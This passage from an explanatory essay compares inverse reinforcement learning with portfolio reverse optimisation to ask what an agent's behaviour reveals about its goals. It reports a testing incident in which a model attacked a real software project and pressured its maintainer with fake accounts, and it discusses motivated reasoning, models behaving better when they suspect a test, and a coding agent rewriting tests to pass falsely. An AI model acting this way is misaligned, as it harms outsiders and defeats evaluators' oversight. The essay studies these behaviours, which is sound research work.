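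The remaining rewards form a cone, meaning that the sum of any two reward functions in the set is also in the set, as is any positive multiple of either. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) show in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that this is normal for a decision-maker with a linear objective and linear constraints. Such a decision-maker almost always has a single best option, at a corner of the permitted region. Each corner is the best choice for a cone of objectives with as many dimensions as there are unknowns, so observing the choice does not determine the exact value of any unknown.

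For an agent that makes many decisions in a row, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the corresponding conditions. Let the reward depend only on the state, let P be the table of transition probabilities under the agent's chosen actions, and let Pₐ be the same table for some alternative action a. The value of each state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows that the chosen actions are optimal exactly when PV is at least as large as PₐV in every state and for every alternative. In other words, the agent always moves towards the states with the highest expected value. Substituting for V gives

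(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

These inequalities are linear in R, and a reward function that is the same in every state always satisfies them. The agent's actions then make no difference to its reward, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. A constant reward therefore can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

Excluding the constant reward by hand would still leave many more plausible candidates. In the coding agent's earlier choice between a three-step repair and a one-step rewrite of the test, suppose a working program is worth 1 to the agent and a test that passes falsely is worth T. Repair is still worth 0.58 and rewriting is worth 0.9T, so an agent that always repairs must have a T below 0.65. An agent with a T of 0 and one with a T of 0.6 would therefore produce identical logs. On a harder program, where repair works only half the time and is worth 0.36, the agent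 with a T of 0.6 would start to cheat, because rewriting the test is worth 0.54 to it.

Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. In finance and operations research, analysts more often pick the candidate closest to an earlier estimate, as Chan and colleagues describe. Both rules produce a single answer, but the extra precision comes from the rule rather than from the observed choices. An observer who always chose the reward with the widest margin would underestimate T in the agent that is close to cheating.

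Mistakes would have helped an observer infer the two agents' rewards. Suppose both agents had a temperature of 0.1 and chose between repairing and rewriting on the original program. The agent with a T of 0 would rewrite the test in 0.3% of sessions, and the one with a T of 0.6 would do so in 39%. The temperature gives their objectives curvature, so a small change in the reward produces a small change in behaviour, from which an observer can infer the change in reward. With a linear objective, which has no curvature, the best choice stays at the same corner as the reward changes, then jumps to another.

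Mean-variance investors' choices are informative for the same reason, since a change in their forecast for Germany changes their German weight. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem for sequential decisions to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, which is also curved. Curvature alone does not guarantee a single answer, since the investor with 37 unknown numbers has a curved problem too. The equations must also be independent and at least as many as the unknowns. How much an observer can learn from a noisy agent's mistakes also depends on having the right model of them.

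### Rewards over many steps

When an agent looks ahead, its choice in one state depends on the rewards it expects later. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s for an agent that maximises reward plus entropy. The agent then takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp([R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)]/α),

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. Taking logarithms gives

R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

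If γ is zero, this is the one-step formula with V(s) as the constant. Otherwise, V(s) also affects the rewards of actions that lead to state s. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can choose any values for V and get a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. An agent with 1,000 states and ten actions per state has 10,000 rewards. Its policy has only 9,000 independent numbers, because the ten probabilities in each state must add to one, so 1,000 values remain free, one for each state.

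Setting V to zero everywhere gives R(s,a) = α log π(a|s), which rewards the agent for doing whatever it already does. This works for any policy that gives every action some probability, even a randomly generated one. Finding a reward function that fits is therefore no evidence that the agent has an objective. Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods in effect treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

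The freedom to choose V is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and Φ is 1 in the state where the coding agent has just rewritten the test, and 0 everywhere else. The agent now earns an extra 0.9 for rewriting the test and loses 1 when it leaves that state. If it leaves on the next step, the loss is worth 0.9 after discounting, and the two cancel. If it stays forever, it loses 0.1 on every step, and those discounted losses also add up to 0.9. The agent can't gain from the change whatever it does, so its behaviour stays the same. Yet the reward for rewriting the test is 0.9 in one version and zero in the other, so a single entry in a table of inferred rewards is not a reliable guide to an agent's attitude to an action. Adding a constant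 to every reward is also potential shaping, with the same Φ in every state.

Skalse and Abate also consider rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If a repair works 80% of the time, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure expects 0.8 from trying. An agent that gets 0.5 for success and 2 for failure also expects 0.8. The second agent would rather fail but is just as keen to try, and no observer can tell the two apart as long as the odds stay the same. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states (S′) without altering the expected total.

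Finally, positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate worked out which of these changes an observer cannot rule out under each standard behavioural model, even when the observer knows the whole policy. In two of the models, the agent chooses partly at random. A maximum causal entropy agent, the kind in the formula above, accounts for its own future randomness. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses with the same exponential formula but values each action as if it will behave perfectly afterwards.

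| Behavioural model | Potential shaping | Redistribution over next states | Positive scaling | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | Open | Open | Open | Any that keep the same best actions |
| Boltzmann-rational, known temperature | Open | Open | Settled | None |
| Maximum causal entropy, known temperature | Open | Open | Settled | None |
| Either noisy model, unknown temperature | Open | Open | Open | None |

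*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the maximum-entropy result to continuous states and actions. In this setting too, the reward for events that never occur under the policy is undetermined.

Shaping, redistribution and scaling do not change how an agent ranks policies in the environment where it was observed. Under either noisy model, a complete record of the agent's behaviour would therefore reveal its second and third choices as well as its favourite, which is useful if the developers plan to block the favourite. An exactly optimal agent reveals only its favourite. If the coding agent always repairs the program, the log is consistent with its next choice being either to ask for help or to delete the project.

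Even the noisy agent's ranking may not hold in a new environment. If the two repair agents work on programs where repairs succeed only 20% of the time, the agent that wants success now expects 0.2 from an attempt, and the one that prefers failure expects 1.7. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how badly an agent could do by one reward if it optimised the other. They prove that if the new transition function differs from the old one in even a single state, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. Changing the discount factor has the same effect whenever the agent's actions affect what happens next.

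These results describe the worst case, and a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose an observer also watches the repair agent where repairs succeed half the time and infers an expected reward of 0.5 for trying, measured against an action of known reward. Only rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure give 0.8 at the old odds and 0.5 at the new ones. For rewards that depend on the state and action, Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. AI agents are easier to study than markets in this respect, because researchers can run the same agent in many environments but can't rerun the world's stock markets with a different covariance matrix.

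### Beliefs and goals

All of these IRL methods normally assume that the agent knows the true transition function, so they attribute whatever it does to its goal. Black and Litterman instead attribute whatever the investor does to beliefs. The two approaches can yield different kinds of conclusion from the same sort of choice, because they assume in advance whether goals or beliefs explain it.

A choice depends on both beliefs and goals, so we cannot infer both from one set of choices alone. If the coding agent's behaviour implies that an attempted repair is worth 0.8 to it, the agent may think repairs work 80% of the time and value a working program at 1, or it may think they work 40% of the time and value a working program at 2.

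For an AI system, the two explanations can call for different remedies. If the coding agent rewrites a test, it may want tests to pass by any means, or it may want a working program and wrongly believe that the test is faulty. Its developers could correct the mistaken belief by giving the agent better information, but that would not stop an agent that wanted to cheat. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the test is correct will conclude that it is cheating in both cases, so an error in the assumed beliefs can cause a large error in the inferred goal.

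Changing the agent's information might settle the matter, though more logs from the same setting would not. The developers could show the agent a proof that the test is correct. If it understands the proof and wants a working program, it will stop rewriting the test. The developers could also offer the agent a choice between a prize if the repair works and the same prize with a known probability of, say, 60%. Because the prize is the same either way, the choice depends only on how likely the agent thinks the repair is to work. The difficulty is finding a prize that the agent wants, and wants equally whether or not the program is fixed.

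### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind treat beliefs as the unknown, as Black and Litterman did. They assume that an observer knows an AI system's goal and that the system pursues it optimally. They represent the system's beliefs as a causal model, which specifies how each feature of the world depends on others and on hidden factors. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. They then ask what the system will do in a different environment.

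The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. In training, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure, and B does better overall, with good outcomes for 60% of patients against 40% for A. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The AI knows how the 40% with that blood pressure fared in training, but the other 60% never had it, so the AI's beliefs about how they would fare at that level could be anything.

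| Treatment | Good outcome at that level, in training | Bad outcome at that level | Not at that level in training | Good outcomes the AI may expect with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges overlap, so the AI may prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything in the training data. In one, 80% of patients on the second drug have a good outcome with B and 20% with A. In the other, 40% have a good outcome with B and 80% with A. An AI could hold either model and behave the same way in training.

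The observer can rule out a treatment only if the highest success rate the AI could expect from it is below the lowest it could expect from the other. Suppose 90% of training patients had the relevant blood pressure, and the share of all patients who had both that blood pressure and a good outcome was 80% under B and 50% under A. Then the AI could expect at least 80% from B and at most 60% from A, so the observer would know that it will not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. They also show that the rule is exact, meaning that if it does not exclude a decision, some causal model that fits the data makes that decision at least as attractive as the alternatives. Past behaviour is a good guide to the AI's choices when the new conditions were common in training, and grounding in several environments narrows the ranges of expected success further.

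If the AI learns that its environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the past data looked like. Even in the original environment, the observer can't determine some of the AI's beliefs. For instance, the observer can never establish that the AI believes its decisions are fair in the sense that a patient would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to another group, because the data never show the same patient in both groups.

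These bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, including some that no sensible AI would learn. An observer who knows something about the AI's causal model, such as which variables share hidden causes, can narrow them. But in practice the bounds may be too narrow, because they assume the AI's beliefs about the training environment are exactly correct. In the medical example, the AI's expected advantage for B over A lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. If the probabilities it believes are off by up to 10 points, the range widens to between −55 and +88.

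Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own goal instead of the recorded health outcome. If there is at least a 90% chance that an outcome recorded as good would also count as good to the AI, B's advantage lies between −64 and +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the record, B's advantage could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, and no amount of past behaviour would rule out either treatment.

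## When the observer misjudges the agent's picture of the world

Bellot and colleagues allow for small errors in the observer's account of an AI's beliefs by widening the range of choices they predict it might make. Reverse optimisation and most IRL methods give no range. They assume the agent sees the world in one particular way and return an objective that fits, so a wrong assumption leads to a wrong objective even if the agent never makes a mistake.

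### Errors of scale and errors of direction

Suppose an investor expects returns μ, believes the covariance matrix is Σ, and holds the best portfolio for a risk aversion of δ, which is w = (1/δ)Σ⁻¹μ. An analyst sees w but assumes a risk aversion of δ̂ and a covariance matrix of Σ̂. The reverse formula then gives

**Π̂ = δ̂Σ̂w = (δ̂/δ)Σ̂Σ⁻¹μ.**

If the analyst has the right covariance matrix, Σ̂ and Σ⁻¹ cancel and (δ̂/δ)μ remains. Every implied return is then too high or too low by the same factor. A wrong covariance matrix instead turns each implied return into a mixture of what the investor expects from all the assets, which changes their proportions and sometimes their signs. (There is an exception for an analyst who gets every volatility wrong by the same percentage. Overestimating them all by 10% multiplies Σ by 1.21, and every implied return with it.)

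An investor with a δ of 2.5 holds 90% in a domestic fund and 10% in a foreign fund, each with a volatility of 20%. Each fund's variance is 0.04, and multiplying that by δ gives 0.1. The implied return on the foreign fund is therefore 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the funds. The table gives the result for this investor and for another who has sold the foreign fund short.

| Domestic and foreign weights | Correlation | Implied domestic return | Implied foreign return |
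|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 (investor's belief) | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 (analyst's assumption) | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| 1.1 and −0.1 | 0.2 (investor's belief) | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| 1.1 and −0.1 | 0 (analyst's assumption) | 11.0% | −1.0% |

Most of the error is in the estimate for the foreign fund, because the analyst multiplies the wrong correlation by the large domestic holding. In the lower half of the table, the investor expects the foreign fund to beat cash but sells it short to hedge the domestic fund. An analyst who assumes that the funds are unrelated sees no use for a hedge, and so must conclude that the investor expects the foreign fund to lose money.

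The analyst could not detect the mistake from the holdings. If we put 9.8%, 8.2% and a correlation of 0.8 into the forward formula, it returns weights of exactly 0.9 and 0.1, because the errors in the returns and the correlation cancel out. They no longer cancel out when circumstances change. If the domestic fund closed, the investor would put 28% of their wealth in the foreign fund, but the analyst would predict 82%. The short seller would switch to holding 12% of their wealth in the foreign fund, but the analyst would predict a short position of 10%.

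Better market data will not necessarily help, because the Σ in the formula is the one the investor believes. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the investor wrongly thinks it is 0.2. An analyst with excellent data will use 0.8 and get the wrong answer, because the right answer requires the investor's mistaken 0.2.

Errors of scale do less harm, as long as nobody compares the results with figures from another source. In the seven-country example, using a δ of 1.75 instead of 2.5 lowers Germany's implied return from 9.0% to 6.3%. A fund manager who forecasts 7% for Germany would buy less than the market weight if the implied return were 9.0%, but more if it were 6.3%.

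In a portfolio, both kinds of error stay in proportion to the mistake that causes them. Misjudging the correlation by 0.01 moves the foreign fund's implied return by only 0.09 points. When an agent plans ahead, a small mistake can cause a much larger error in the inferred rewards.

### Temperature, discounting and transitions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study an observer who has the right kind of behavioural model but the wrong value for one of its parameters. They measure the resulting error in the inferred reward on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, where 0 means the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does and 1 means it ranks them in the opposite order.

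A wrong temperature does no damage at all on this scale. For an agent that makes a single choice, an observer who assumes a temperature of α̂ infers

r̂(a) = α̂ log π(a) + constant = (α̂/α)r(a) + constant,

so α̂/α plays the same part as δ̂/δ. The rewards come out too large or too small by a common factor, and the agent's ranking of its options stays the same. This also holds for agents that make many decisions, under both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum causal entropy model. The proof goes back to Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where they judged an inferred reward simply right or wrong, with no measure of how wrong.

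With the discount factor, by contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has it even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning that one gives almost no guidance about the other. The result holds for exactly optimal agents and for both noisy models, and it requires only that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

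To see how a tiny error can do this, suppose the coding agent has finished a program. It can hand the program over at once, or run the tests first and hand it over a step later. Handing over is worth 1 to the agent, and running the tests is worth nothing in itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing first is therefore worth 0.9, compared with 1 for handing over at once. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent skips the tests in 73% of sessions, and an observer who knows the temperature can infer from that figure the 0.1 gap between the two values.

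Now suppose the observer thinks the discount factor is 0.91. Let d be the reward for handing over at once, t the reward for running the tests, and u the reward for handing over afterwards. Any rewards that satisfy

d − t − 0.91u = 0.1

fit the log. One solution is a d of 1, a t of 0 and a u of 0.989, which is almost right. Another is a d of 1, a t of 46.4 and a u of −50, which describes an agent that loves running tests and hates handing over the program afterwards. It fits just as well, since 1 − 46.4 + 45.5 is 0.1. But at the agent's real discount factor of 0.9, the sum is 1 − 46.4 + 45, or −0.4. By this reward the agent ought to test first, although it usually does the opposite.

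The two solutions differ by potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor used in the shaping. At any other discount factor, part of the shaping remains. Here the remainder is one hundredth of the shaping, but it can be arbitrarily large because the shaping can be. Shaping heavily in opposite directions gives two rewards that fit the log equally well but rank policies in nearly opposite orders at the real discount factor, so the true reward can't be close to both.

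Errors in the transition function cause the same problem through redistribution, which moves reward among the possible results of an action. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent moving around a grid. On a dry floor, it goes where it intends to. On a slippery floor, when it tries to go right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose the agent gets −1 for a step straight right and 2 for either diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Trying to go right on a slippery floor then earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the agent heads right. An observer who believes the floor is dry will conclude that the agent likes going straight right, even though that step has a reward of −1. The theorem again holds for an error of any size, even one confined to a single action in a single state.

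Black and Litterman avoid this sensitivity because only one set of returns fits the holdings once they fix δ and Σ. In IRL, many rewards fit the observed choices, and some are enormous, which can magnify a small error in a parameter.

These are worst-case results, though. A single pair of rewards that violates the guarantee is enough to void it, even if almost every other pair satisfies it. Few observers would believe a reward of 46.4 for running tests. In the example, the observer's error changes the agent's apparent preference by 0.01u, so the preference is reversed only if u is below −10. An observer who considered only rewards between −2 and 2 would be wrong about the gap by at most 0.02 and would get the ranking right.

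It also helps to restrict what the agent is assumed to care about. For the noisy agent that chooses between repairing a program and rewriting its test, the true reward for a false pass, T, is 0.6. If the observer assumes that the agent cares only about the final result and sets the reward for a working program at 1, using a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 gives a T of 0.615, which is close enough for most purposes. But the temperature now matters, because the observer can no longer rescale all the rewards together. Assuming a temperature of 0.2 when it is really 0.1 lowers T to 0.55.

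Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this general kind. They also sketch a probabilistic version, in which a guarantee that covers only simple rewards will usually be enough if the true reward is probably simple and the method looks for simple rewards. But the true reward has to be in the restricted set, and an observer cannot establish that from behaviour alone. For example, developers may have rewarded an AI system for running tests during training, and it may now run them for their own sake. An observer who considered only rewards for final results would have to explain the testing by some other goal.

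### Options the observer gets wrong

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent had to choose from. Richard Roll raised this kind of objection to tests of the CAPM in 1977. The shares used to represent the market portfolio may be optimal when the true market portfolio is not, or the other way round.

Assets the analyst leaves out also distort implied returns. Suppose the investor with 90% in the domestic fund also has a job. The future pay is worth as much as the portfolio and has a volatility of 10%. Its correlation is 0.5 with the foreign fund and zero with the domestic one. Buying more of the foreign fund therefore adds to a risk the investor already bears through the job. With everything measured relative to the size of the portfolio, the extra return needed to justify this is 2.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points. The investor must therefore expect 5.3% from the foreign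 fund, but an analyst who sees only the brokerage account infers 2.8%, even with everything else right.

In IRL the corresponding mistake is a misspecified choice set. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who showed that it can sometimes be catastrophic. The coding agent whose test file was read-only during training is a simple example. It could not have rewritten the test, so the log contains no information about T. An observer who doesn't know about the file permissions sees ten thousand sessions in which the agent apparently could have rewritten the test and never did. If the observer assumes exact optimality, they will infer that T is below 0.65. Under the noisy model with a temperature of 0.1, they will infer that the agent dislikes a false pass.

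Leaving out an option that the agent did have is often less serious. Under the noisy model, the ratio between the probabilities of repairing the program and asking for help doesn't depend on the other options, so an observer who sees a single choice can still compare those two. Over several steps, though, the omission can matter a great deal. For example, an agent might often open a settings file because it can extend its own time limit from there. If the observer's model doesn't include that action, the observer will have to infer that the agent values opening the file for its own sake.

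As with the covariance matrix, the agent's beliefs matter more than the facts. An agent that wrongly thinks the test file is locked will behave just like one whose file really is locked. To infer the agent's goal, the observer has to know what the agent thought it could do and what it thought would happen as a result.

### AI systems that suspect a test

Researchers learn about AI systems largely by testing them, and the systems increasingly consider whether they are in a test. Suppose an AI can finish its task only by attacking a stranger's software project. Finishing is worth G to the AI, harming a real person costs it H, and it believes with probability p that the stranger is simulated. It will attack if

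G > (1 − p)H.

An observer who assumes that the AI takes the stranger to be real sets p to zero and infers from an attack that H is less than G. If p was actually 0.9, H could be almost ten times G. Conversely, an AI that thinks researchers are grading its conduct may hold back for the sake of the grade, and an observer who doesn't realise this will attribute its restraint to concern for the stranger.

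The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in July 2026. The task was a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which AISI examined that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

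The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". That suggests a fairly innocent explanation, in which it wanted to solve the exercise and mistook the maintainer for part of it. In the inequality, p was high and H might have been high too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing the information the model was given. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was working from just before it submitted the code, removed the misleading words, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they let the model carry on, with a simulator standing in for the internet.

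Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. If those answers reflect what the model believed while it was working, p fell a long way without changing the model's behaviour, so H must be small compared with G.

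An agent's stated beliefs may not reflect its picture of the world. In its reasoning and in many of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, often on very weak grounds. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though such files are common in projects run by humans. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is a drive to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

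Black and Litterman, like IRL, assume that beliefs and goals are separate inputs to a choice, and motivated reasoning undermines that assumption. Imagine an investor who buys German shares out of attachment to home and then talks themselves into a forecast of 9.5%. An analyst who asked for the forecast would find that it fully justified the holding and would never discover the attachment. In the same way, an observer who accepts that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated will find nothing wrong with its goals. The model will attack real people whether H is low or p rises whenever an attack would be useful, so the difference matters little for predicting its behaviour. It matters more for correcting the model, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

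An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about the maintainer. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This fits an objective that gives some weight to instructions and very little to harm done to strangers, although three attacks against a direct order are still a concern.

An observer who takes p from a model's answers can reach different conclusions about H depending on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in one comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between words and actions remained in only three of them.

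Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often the models would attack an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, they looked in its reasoning for why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
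| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have identical records in the middle column. An observer who assumed that both models could have delivered an attack would infer the same restraint in both. But GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles, so those obstacles, rather than restraint, may explain its clean record, as in the example of the locked test file. This evidence comes from the models' own reasoning, which does not always reflect why they act as they do.

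GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, the model stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought no real people were involved, in which case the figure overstates its willingness to harm them. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. The attacks were outside the task even in a simulation, and models sometimes wrongly believe they are in one. OpenAI has found signs of that belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

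Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The later models may care more about harm, or they may be better at noticing when someone is checking, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell which. If the models are better at noticing, their overall attack rate could be much lower than their rate when they think the situation is real. For example, if a model suspects a test in 90% of runs, never attacks in those runs, and attacks in 1% of runs overall, then it attacks in 10% of the runs where it thinks the situation is real.

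## When the behaviour is not optimal

An observer can know exactly what an agent believes and still infer the wrong objective, because the agent may have chosen badly. The observer can't detect the mistake from the formula Π = δΣw, which turns any weights into implied returns. If a clerk accidentally swaps two weights in the seven-country portfolio, putting 61.5% into German shares and 5.5% into American ones, the implied returns become 14.7% for Germany and 7.3% for the United States. The clerk's portfolio would be optimal for an investor who expected those returns.

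Reverse optimisation derives seven expected returns from seven portfolio weights, so it can find returns that would make even a bad portfolio optimal. An analyst may well doubt that anybody expects 14.7% from German shares, but only because the analyst knows something about investors' forecasts. Observing a single policy has the same limitation, because every policy is optimal under some reward function. To detect a mistake, an observer needs either more choices or independent evidence about the agent.

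### How far a mistake spreads

Let w be the best portfolio given the investor's beliefs, and let w + e be the one the investor actually holds, where e is the list of errors in the weights. The analyst then infers

**Π̂ = δΣ(w + e) = Π + δΣe.**

If the seven-country investor mistakenly moves 5 percentage points of the portfolio from American to German shares, Germany's implied return rises from 9.0% to 9.5%. France's rises by 0.3 points, because French shares move closely with German ones, and America's hardly changes. Fifty years of data leave a market's average return uncertain by 2.6 points, so an error of half a point seems tolerable.

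The error can grow when the analyst uses the implied returns to predict what the investor would do in new conditions. If the covariance matrix changes from Σ to Σ′, the forward formula multiplies the error in the returns by (1/δ)Σ′⁻¹, so the predicted weights are wrong by

**Σ′⁻¹Σe.**

The matrices cancel when nothing has changed, leaving an error of just e, but when they differ the error can be many times larger. The table gives an example in which an investor can hold only American shares, German shares and cash, and expects excess returns of 6.5% on the American shares and 9% on the German ones. The investor makes the same 5-point mistake, and the correlation between the two markets later rises from 0.653 to 0.95.

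| | American shares | German shares |
|---|---|---|
| Best portfolio at the old correlation | 49% | 27% |
| What the investor holds | 44% | 32% |
| Best portfolio at the new correlation | 70% | 3% |
| Analyst's prediction at the new correlation | 29% | 33% |

The analyst has inferred 6.5% for America, which is right, and 9.5% for Germany, which is half a point too high. The two markets have a correlation of 0.95, which makes them close substitutes. An investor who holds one against the other takes little risk, so half a point of extra return justifies a large bet. A 5-point error in the observed weights therefore produces a 41-point error in the predicted weight of American shares.

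### Agents that are nearly indifferent

Skalse and Abate prove a theorem about policies that sounds much worse. It covers every continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward produces a small change in the policy. Both standard noisy models are continuous. For any such model and any distance between policies, however small, there are two rewards that produce policies within that distance of each other but rank policies in almost opposite orders. Observers estimate policies from finite logs, so their estimates are always slightly wrong.

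This is consistent with the portfolio result because the two results measure error differently. δΣe is an absolute error, in percentage points of return. Skalse and Abate's distance depends only on a reward's direction. They remove the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking of policies, rescale the remainder to length 1, and then compare. If an agent is nearly indifferent between its options, very little remains to rescale, so a tiny error can reverse its direction.

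Suppose the coding agent values repairing a program 0.001 more than rewriting its test. At a temperature of 0.1, it repairs in 50.25% of sessions. An observer who estimates 49.75% will infer that it values rewriting 0.001 more. The inferred difference is wrong by only 0.002, but the two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. With a log of 10,000 sessions, an observer would still infer the wrong order 31% of the time.

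The same thing can happen with a portfolio. An investor who holds 1% in German shares and the rest in cash has an implied German return of 0.18%. If a mistake leaves them 1% short instead, the implied return is −0.18%. The absolute error is smaller than in the seven-country example, but the analyst concludes that the investor expects German shares to do worse than cash.

An observer might hope to avoid the problem by ruling out very small rewards. Skalse and Abate show that fixing the overall size of the reward is not enough. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for everything it does, plus 0.001 for repairs, has a reward function of ordinary size and is still nearly indifferent. The observer would need to know that the agent's preferences between options are neither very weak nor extremely strong. (Extremely strong preferences cause trouble because they push the probabilities of all the inferior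 actions so close to zero that an observer cannot rank them.)

How much this matters depends on how the observer uses the reward. Someone who predicts that the nearly indifferent agent will repair 49.75% of the time will be very accurate. But a developer who trains a new system to maximise the inferred reward will get one that always rewrites the test. Skalse and Abate designed their distance for this second use.

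### Every reward fits some planner

All of these errors are small departures from a known behavioural model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong consider an observer who does not know how rational the agent is. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. Perfect optimisation is one possible planner, and decision-making with a particular set of biases is another. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

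Any reward is then possible, because a planner may ignore the reward. Here are four pairs of planner and reward that fit a coding agent that always repairs the program.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy | 1 for a working program |
| Chooses the worst policy | −1 for a working program |
| Repairs programs whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent in fact takes |

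In the first row, repair is worth 0.58 to the agent and rewriting the test is worth 0, so a maximiser repairs. In the second row, repair is worth −0.58 and rewriting is still worth 0, so a minimiser also repairs. If the odds change or a new option appears, every value in the second row is still the negative of the value in the first, so the two agents still act alike. Watching a noisy agent in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity in its reward, but no number of environments is enough to tell the maximiser from the minimiser.

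The minimiser also appears in reverse optimisation. With a δ of −2.5, the formula Π = δΣw gives an implied German return of −9.0%. The market weights therefore fit an investor who expects German shares to lose 9% a year against cash, enjoys risk, and always picks the available portfolio they like least. Black and Litterman exclude this investor by using a positive δ.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because a programmer can build them from the policy with a few extra lines. The minimiser needs only a couple more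 minus signs than the maximiser.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer than any of these. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what the person will pay for chocolate, and why they affect what the person will pay for wine less. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this last step as a conjecture, and their whole argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as inserting a minus sign are short. Designing a language in which the right answer is the shortest would require already knowing the right answer.

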